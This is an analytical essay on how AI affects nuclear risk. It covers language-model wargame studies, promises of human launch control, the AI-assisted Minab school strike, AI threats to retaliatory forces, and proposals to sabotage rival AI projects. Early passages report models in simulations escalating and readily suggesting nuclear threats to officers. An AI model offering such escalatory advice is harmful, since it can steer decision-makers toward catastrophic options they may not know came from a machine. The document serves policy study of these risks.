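Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that users can make one small model less aggressive if they want to. An officer whose commander wants forceful options could instruct the model to be more aggressive. The scoring also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a policy of giving in to every demand would have scored well. The crisis still got worse over the 14 days with either intervention,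 though by about 40% less than without one.

None of these percentages is an estimate of P(war), AI's contribution to the chance of a large nuclear war. In the simulations, a model playing a leader launches by choosing an option from a menu, with no cabinet to persuade and nobody who might refuse the order. Payne's games always had a winner, which a real nuclear war might not. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their benchmark can't show whether experts would have threatened less. When they let models reject all the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

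The results bear more directly on staff work. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model readily suggests nuclear threats, one may end up on the list of options given to the commander, who might never learn that it came from a model. In 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship, acting on a report that an analyst had written with a chatbot, so such advice can influence an operation before anyone checks it.

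### Would leaders hand over the decision?

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that studies of models with launch authority are a distraction, because no government is likely to grant it. A suitable system would have to resist every enemy attempt to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there are no nuclear wars to train it on. But the essay gives more weight to politics. It argues that leaders are too confident to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine against their own judgement. Voters would punish any who tried, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch.

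On this view, armed forces also have little use for AI in a launch decision. They want it for conventional war, in which they must repeatedly find small, moving targets, hit them and check the result. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually picked in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. The political argument is persuasive about delegation but less so about advice, because a model can do harm without overruling a leader if its advice confidently supports what the leader already fears.

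Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable, whether or not it trusts the machine. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's defence. Those countries might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. They would have less reason to doubt it if a computer would launch the attack regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to British members of parliament and the general public in a survey experiment. Respondents found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

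A vain or power-hungry leader might find this attractive, since they would still decide whether to switch the system on. But survey respondents accept that the system works as described. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that the machine existed and that nobody in Moscow could turn it off, and Russian leaders would have good reason to keep an off switch and lie about it. If they did give up control, a false alarm or a misread border clash could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

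The Soviet Union set a precedent for partial automation with Dead Hand, or Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed Soviet leaders. It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version. Such a system could reduce the danger of launch on warning, because leaders who expect retaliation to happen without them can wait. It becomes more dangerous if a state uses it to support an invasion.

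### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all seven nuclear-armed states other than Israel and North Korea have publicly promised, in varying words, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

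AI Frontiers suggests that Biden and Xi may have agreed easily because neither would have considered the alternative. If so, the statement changed little, though it may make it more awkward for a later leader to threaten automated launch. Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz worry about most, is among the seven. A revived Dead Hand might not even break the promise, since a human officer would make the final decision, alone in a bunker and relying only on the system's report that Moscow had been destroyed.

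The larger gap is that these commitments cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a strike after reading a summary written by a language model, or after seeing a forged video, would still have kept every promise of human control. One state would also struggle to check another's compliance, because the software would be part of the other's most secret system.

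### Arms racing and miscalculation

AI Frontiers names three ways in which AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war: arms racing, miscalculation and speed. It dismisses the scenario in which an AI launches nuclear weapons on its own.

Arms races tend to leave both sides feeling less secure, and the essay predicts that AI will make this worse. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but leaders seem to think that a similar gap in AI would leave them helpless. They may also fear that a rival who gets ahead in AI will stay ahead permanently, which could give them a motive to attack. Since nobody knows which uses of AI will matter most in war, any advance by the other side may look decisive. These fears could make leaders more likely to believe the worst in a crisis, though the essay doesn't estimate how much.

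Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, videos or recordings that pass for real ones, can lead to miscalculation. In a nuclear crisis, one might show a leader announcing an attack, or the aftermath of a massacre that never happened. It could mislead leaders directly, or enrage the public and make it politically harder for leaders to back down. It would also make any later false alarm more convincing. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could make a deepfake far more easily than it could fool their satellites.

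According to an essay in AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The essay gives no case of a forgery leading anyone to move nuclear forces. Leaders who suspect a video is fake can ask their intelligence services or call the other side. The danger is greatest when they have no time to check or no longer believe the other side.

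Leaders can also deceive themselves. Before the First World War, European governments believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief helped hurry them into a war in which those technologies favoured the defender. AI Frontiers finds the same belief in current claims that AI rewards whoever strikes first. Rivals can't measure the quality of each other's AI the way they can count missiles and ships, and arms races encourage exaggeration. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in a live conflict, where neither side can be sure how the systems will interact.

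### Speed, and the war with Iran

The essay's main example of dangerous speed is the boost-glide weapon, which separates from its rocket after launch and manoeuvres towards its target. According to AI Frontiers, AI-enabled guidance helps these weapons steer around sensors and defences, and the weapons cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Leaders under that much pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days but had time to drop them.

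The loss of time may be smaller than this suggests. A boost-glide weapon needs a rocket, so satellites would still give warning of the launch. But leaders would lose early confirmation by radar and a clear idea of where the weapon is heading. Even without AI, missiles fired from submarines close to shore already leave them with almost no time.

AI has had a clearer effect on the pace of conventional war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It contains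 Anthropic's language model Claude and reportedly helped commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half, according to a Washington Post story relayed by Common Dreams. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, but there is no final count. In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The US government rejected the findings.

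AI's role is less certain. Officials cited by Bloomberg said a separate Pentagon investigation pointed to outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Some analysts had noticed the new walls and the playground, but the main targeting database still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released the investigation and planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

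Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and the original error does seem to have been human. But a reviewer who consulted the same outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target, so human approval was not an independent check. Faster planning also left less time to look at a recent photograph. More automation might have helped. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for human review.

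Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In a war between nuclear powers, the same kind of error could destroy a command post or missile launcher that the victim was counting on for retaliation. Its leaders would then have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the strike was a mistake or the start of an attempt to disarm them.

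## AI and the survival of retaliatory forces

How leaders interpreted such a strike would depend heavily on how many of their weapons they expected to survive a larger one. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states' confidence in their second-strike capability to largely determine how AI affects nuclear risk. States that are more confident have less reason to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

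Deterrence requires both the potential attacker and the defender to believe that the defender could retaliate. If the defender alone loses confidence in its ability to retaliate, it may prepare for an attack that nobody is planning.

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China use all three and also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat such forces, and AI might help with each. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the command links so that nobody can order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

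### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has *N* launchers with one single-warhead missile each, and an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability *p*. The average number that survive is

*N*(1 − *p*).

If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is *p*^*N*. For 100 launchers, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
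|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying 90 of 100 hidden missiles would be extraordinarily difficult, and each of the remaining ten could still wreck a city. Submarines make the attacker's problem worse because one can carry as many as 200 warheads. A country that sank nine out of ten submarines might still suffer a catastrophic attack from the last.

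Strategists disagree about how much partial success is worth. Most academics think that if 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would get through, destroying the other 90% hardly matters. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that is right, AI that raised *p* from 50% to 95% would matter a great deal, because it would cut the average number of surviving weapons from 50 to five and make American threats more believable. Winter-Levy points out that how much damage a country would accept is a political question.

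The figures in the table hold only if the launchers' fates are independent, which they are not if all the launchers share a weakness. Suppose the attacker can destroy only half the launchers but has a 10% chance of disabling the command network that all of them need. The chance of no retaliation at all is then 10%, nearly 4,000 times higher than when the attacker destroys 90% of the launchers and the network is safe. But the average number of missiles that could still retaliate is 45 rather than ten, so a government that looked only at the average would think it had become safer.

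Shared weaknesses can also ruin an attack. With a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker expects a 90% chance of destroying them all. If there is also a 10% chance that some disguise has fooled its tracking software everywhere, the chance of complete success falls to 81%. If the disguise has worked, most of the enemy's missiles could survive.

### Submarines

Radar is almost useless under water, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and help underwater drones follow a submarine once they find it.

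Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can't easily overcome the noise. A sonar system searching a large area must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether it has heard a submarine or only the sea. If it is too sensitive, false alarms swamp the operators, and if it is less sensitive, it misses quiet submarines. The submarine can also move into an area that the searcher has just covered. In the standard model of random search, the probability of having found it by time *t* is

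1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. After three sweeps the probability is 95%, and reaching 99.9% takes about seven. Even then, the searcher has found one submarine once, whereas a disarming strike requires it to know where all of them are at the same moment.

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China and Russia keep theirs closer to home, in waters they defend with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. New sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain in home waters than off a distant enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects them to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, and thinks these submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. Some countries' submarines are more vulnerable than others, however. The US Navy was good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines for parts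 of the Cold War, and China's are probably still easier to hear than America's.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried about satellites. Radar could detect a submarine's surface wake, and laser pulses could reveal a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that even a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres. Satellite radar might detect these if it were focused on the right spot, but its operators would already need to know where the submarine was. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine makes no detectable waves. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could track submarines consistently, and today's drones have little power and can't easily communicate under water.

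### Mobile launchers

Trucks are easier to find. Darkness and cloud mean that ordinary satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30% of the time, but radar works in all conditions. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching a given area 75% of the time, in enough detail to see objects a metre across, would take 88 radar satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million. Each covers far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could keep persistent watch. A thousand would cost $5–10 billion to build, so cost no longer rules this out. Satellites already produce more images than human analysts can examine, but AI could sort through them.

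The software would still have to distinguish missile launchers from lorries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose carrier looked just like a common commercial lorry, and nobody could have told the two apart in satellite images. Armies can also hang netting over roads, build decoys or broadcast fake radio traffic, which generative AI makes easier. If a country saves its best disguises for wartime, an attacker can't find out beforehand whether its software would identify the disguised launchers.

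A mobile launcher is hard to destroy even after it has been found, because it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that covering the area one launcher could reach during a submarine missile's ten-minute flight would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. Covering 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads. With accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby, one or two warheads per launcher would be enough, but moving the missiles into range would alarm the other side. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance, which would be easier to verify than a limit on software.

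### Missile defence and command links

A missile shield that would fail against a full attack might be able to handle the missiles left after a first strike. If interceptors stopped 80% of the missiles they faced, an attacker that had destroyed 90 of 100 launchers would be hit by two missiles on average instead of ten, and would have an 11% chance of not being hit at all. AI could help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, but its training data would have to come from missile tests that the other side can hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

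Pimpale expects AI to make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and paperwork and cutting the cost of military hardware tenfold. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. The evidence for even a tenfold reduction is thin. At the two launch companies Pimpale examines, manufacturing, materials and other direct costs make up 31–51% of spending, so if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which is possible, since some satellite components sell for many times the price of their materials. A shield of tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors would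 also take years to build, and rivals could see it being built and add missiles and decoys in the meantime.

The risk from a cyberattack on command links is harder to judge. Because weapons share these links, an attack could prevent a whole arsenal from being launched. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that anyone could hack the weapons themselves, which are not networked, but think the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. American nuclear command has more than 150 component systems, with many backups. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, so it would have to test on a model of a system it only partly understands. A cyberattack might still delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more launchers.

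Some countries have prepared for the loss of command. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Dead Hand system had a similar purpose. These arrangements make a disarming strike less attractive, but they also leave the decision to retaliate to people or machines with very little information.

### From fear to war

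AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't make a disarming strike possible. Geist and Lohn reached this conclusion after RAND, an American research institute, held three workshops with nuclear and AI experts in 2017. A tracking system can be destabilising if rivals merely think it works, and it may be more dangerous when it nearly works than when it fully does. They give the example of Russia, which had planned to rely on mobile missiles but came to doubt that these could escape American surveillance. Apparently because of this fear, Russia reinvested in large silo missiles, which can't be hidden and may have to be launched before incoming warheads arrive.

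A state that fears for its arsenal can send its submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and raise their alert level. It can drive the launchers faster, cut radio traffic that might reveal them, and let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps make the arsenal harder to destroy but increase the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch. Dispersal can also look like preparation for an attack, and a rival that sees it begin may think it has a last chance to hit the launchers at their bases.

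The nuclear scholar Austin Long goes further in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), suggesting that a ruler who fears assassination but trusts no successor might want an AI copy of their judgement to decide on retaliation. Horowitz doubts that most leaders would give up so much control, and notes that militaries want reliable weapons. But he too thinks that states which feel vulnerable are more likely to take such risks.

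A simple calculation shows when fear creates pressure to fire first. Suppose a leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability *r*. Waiting leads to harm *B* if the attack comes and to none if it doesn't. Firing first leads to harm *A*, from the enemy weapons that survive. A leader who cared only about reducing the expected harm to their own country would fire first if

*r* > *A*/*B*.

If a first strike would reduce the harm by only a tenth, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming, compared with 20% if it would reduce the harm by four-fifths. The temptation to strike first is therefore greatest for the side that can destroy most of the other's weapons. The weaker side gains little by starting a war, since it would suffer a devastating response anyway. But it has a strong reason to launch as soon as it believes an attack is under way, which makes false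 alarms more dangerous. The stronger side knows this, and may raise its own estimate of *r*.

Neither side can easily check whether such fears are justified, because a country could use AI to get more from the intelligence it already collects without building anything a satellite could photograph. Its rivals could miss a real breakthrough or imagine one, and a country that lacked the capability would find that hard to prove. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, so no agreement now caps the build-up that these fears encourage.

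Small arsenals are the easiest to threaten, and a war with North Korea would probably burn too few cities to cause the worst nuclear winters. But according to Geist and Lohn, Russia and China fear that technology for tracking a minor power's launchers could later threaten their own. This fear could raise the risk of the larger wars that matter most for food preparedness.

### Would superintelligence end deterrence?

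Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib take the possibility seriously. A country that could do this might become the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else. But they are unsure that any country could, and warn against assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI can do anything. The RAND workshops largely set superintelligence aside, on the grounds that it would either save or destroy humanity and make the nuclear balance irrelevant. That leaves out a period in which one government controls AI far ahead of its rivals' but still has to worry about their missiles.

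Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence would probably survive even then. Superintelligence could not change how sound travels through seawater, or make a bunker 700 metres underground easy to destroy. But they acknowledge that an AI might discover a way of detecting submarines that nobody has thought of, so this limit is weaker than it sounds. It is harder to get around the fact that no country can rehearse a simultaneous attack on every enemy submarine, launcher and silo. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads, and risking the president's own country being destroyed if the AI was wrong. A president who had seen the same AI proved right about everything else might be less cautious.

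The survival of retaliatory forces depends largely on whether the leading country can turn progress in AI into military power faster than its rivals can adapt. Countermeasures such as decoys and netting don't require advanced AI, but armed forces take time to adopt them. If AI improved from human level to far beyond it within months, an arsenal could be unusually vulnerable at times. This scenario is no longer remote. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) cites a July warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that such rapid progress could change their conclusion.

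A state that lost its second-strike capability might turn to cruder threats. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could hide nuclear weapons in a remote part of its own territory and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating them there, without firing a missile. This threat is less convincing than it sounds because the soot in a nuclear winter comes mainly from burning cities, and a remote site would have little to burn.

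A state falling behind could also try to stop its rival's AI from getting that far. Pimpale argues that sabotage would work only if it came before the rival had trained AI good enough to secure its lead. A government that believed this would have a reason to strike while its own nuclear weapons were still safe.

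## Preventive strikes to stop a rival's AI project

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could bomb its data centres, cut off their electricity, corrupt its software or assassinate its researchers. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses all of these options in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as humans. An attack on an AI project need not involve nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, both have them.

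### When attacking looks better than waiting

Let *q* be the probability that the rival, if left alone, gains lasting dominance, and *D* the harm this would do to the state considering an attack. The expected loss from waiting is *qD*. An attack removes only a share *s* of that loss, because it may fail or merely cause a delay. It also has ordinary costs *C*, such as lost trade and conventional retaliation, and it adds a probability *n* of a nuclear war that would do harm *N*. Attacking looks better than waiting if

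*C* + *nN* + (1 − *s*)*qD* < *qD*,

which simplifies to

*C* + *nN* < *sqD*.

Suppose some leaders rate nuclear war as a loss of 100, domination by a rival as a loss of 40 and the ordinary losses from an attack as 2. They think an attack would halve the chance of domination. With these invented numbers, the highest risk of nuclear war they would accept depends on how far ahead they think the rival is.

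| Believed chance that the rival will dominate | Expected loss an attack prevents | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0% |
| 30% | 6 | 4% |
| 50% | 10 | 8% |
| 90% | 18 | 16% |

If an attack carries a 3% risk of nuclear war, a leader who thinks the rival has a 50% chance of dominance would order it, but one who puts that chance at 20% would not, even if they agreed about everything except AI. The decision also depends on how well the attack works. If the rival could rebuild quickly, so that an attack removed only a tenth of the danger, even a leader who was 90% sure of the rival's dominance would accept no more than a 1.6% risk of nuclear war.

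Some evidence suggests that officials would reason roughly this way. RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds preventive attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first country's lead will last. In exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

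The size of the rival's lead matters more than who finishes first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. *D* also depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks it would, so he sees less reason to take extreme measures to avoid coming second. But a leader who wrongly believed deterrence was about to fail would still be tempted to attack.

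Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a state with AGI may expect its attack to work better and the retaliation to do less damage. A state that is behind also has options short of war. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies develop AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

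### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed turning this temptation into a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no state will bid for sole AI dominance if every state knows that its rivals will sabotage the attempt.

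Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of sabotage that starts with espionage, to learn how far along the rival's project is. Next comes secret interference, such as an insider or hacker degrading a training run so that the developers get a disappointing model without knowing why. If that fails, the state can launch open cyberattacks, for instance to disable a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it. Above that come physical attacks on the data centre, which the three expect to be unnecessary in most cases. At the top, states threaten targets unrelated to AI, and the conflict becomes an ordinary confrontation between great powers.

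The proposal's supporters suggest several ways to keep this from ending in war. Each side would explain in advance what it would attack and why, so that a rival could recognise limited sabotage as a warning. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. Governments would avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections could replace much of the spying. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the supporters also want the United States to state the threat openly and expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

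MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave like this and partly advice that they should. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal blurs the two. A defender of MAIM conceded in a reply to their essay that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. A government can agree that rivals will be tempted to attack and still reject the advice to leave its own data centres exposed.

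### Knowing when to act

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a state can usually tell when missiles are coming. AI progress is gradual, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could say which small American advance should trigger a strike. AI progress is also hard to observe. Spies and satellites can help a government count a rival's chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had cost far less than its US competitors. A government could also wrongly take chips stockpiled for ordinary cloud computing as a sign of a race to superintelligence.

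Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an "intelligence recursion" is a recognisable red line. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it might take days or weeks.

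The example above shows why timing matters. With a 50% chance of dominance and a 3% risk of nuclear war, an attack prevents an expected loss of 10 but adds an expected loss of 5, for a net gain of 5. But suppose the leaders could wait six months and learn for certain whether the rival was heading for dominance. Half the time they would learn that it wasn't, and call off the attack. Waiting would then be better if a later attack could still remove more than 37.5% of the danger, compared with 50% today. If the rival is moving too fast for that, these numbers favor attacking at once, despite a 50% chance that the rival isn't heading for dominance.

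Leaders have more reason to delay a strike when they have good intelligence about a rival's project, and less when they may soon lose the chance to attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A faster race would shorten that period, but it would also give leaders less time to resolve their doubts before they lost the chance to attack. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, adds that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

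Hendrycks and Khoja think that these problems arise in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM reduces them by encouraging inspection and communication. They are right that states would have reasons to attack even if nobody had invented the term. But a government that had publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous project would also be under pressure to do so even if the evidence was ambiguous.

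### Whether sabotage would work

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early criticism of MAIM in March 2025. They doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that gave up its AI project to avoid sabotage would lose much the same thing as one that suffered it. Mazarr restates their other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

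Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could also rebuild a ruined data centre, resume training elsewhere, spread the computing across many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most AI companies have weak security and fragile supply chains, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a project.

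Both sides may be right, because they have different goals in mind. Destroying a few of the largest sites could delay a project by months without hitting hundreds of targets, but permanently removing a country's ability to build superintelligence would be much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only needs to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, but even that might take repeated attacks. Each attack would risk escalation and give the victim another reason to hide what remained of its project.

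The most serious objection to preventive strikes is that they could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the threat could also apply to a country that attacked the power supply of an American data centre. If vague threats work, they may therefore deter countries from sabotaging AI projects as well as from developing them.

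### Restraint and riding out the transition

Mazarr also objects that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the promise with better intelligence and enough investment that neither falls far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing society for disruption. These measures include disaster recovery and infrastructure protection, but not food.

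*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach. It proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and losing the race would be less disastrous. In the inequality, protecting the industry lowers *s* for the attacker, and the countermeasures lower *D* for the United States. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it.

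This conflicts with MAIM on whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily protected project would alarm rivals, while Frelinger and Mueller think an exposed one would tempt them to attack. Protection seems the better choice once it is in place, since rivals have little reason to launch an attack that can't succeed. But a rival that saw a country start to bury its data centres might attack before the work was finished.

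Mueller's cheaper suggestion is that the leading country should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little control over such claims, because AI companies attract investment by making them.

Mazarr's plan also depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to act. This assumption looks less safe after the July 2026 warning about automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. Automated research would not guarantee a sudden leap, but a rival might act before knowing whether one was coming.

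### What past preventive strikes suggest

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since 1945. The best-known cases are these:

| Target | What the other side did | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | US officials debated preventive war, and Truman and Eisenhower rejected it | From 1949 | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered a strike and sounded out Moscow | No | No attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
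| China, 1969 | Soviet officials raised the idea of a strike during a border conflict | Yes | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | No | No immediate retaliation |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor | No | No retaliation |
| Iran, from about 2010 | Sabotage and assassinations, then air strikes in 2025 and war in 2026 | No | Missile exchanges and a large conventional war |

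In these cases, states attacked only countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China in 1964 but held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet. The cases are too few to establish a rule, and secret sabotage of nuclear-armed rivals may have happened undetected. Still, the pattern suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres.

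Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid, the usual example of a successful preventive strike. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. However, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to replace a hesitant weapons programme with a determined, secret one. Survivors of a strike on an AI project might similarly move their work to hidden sites under military control.

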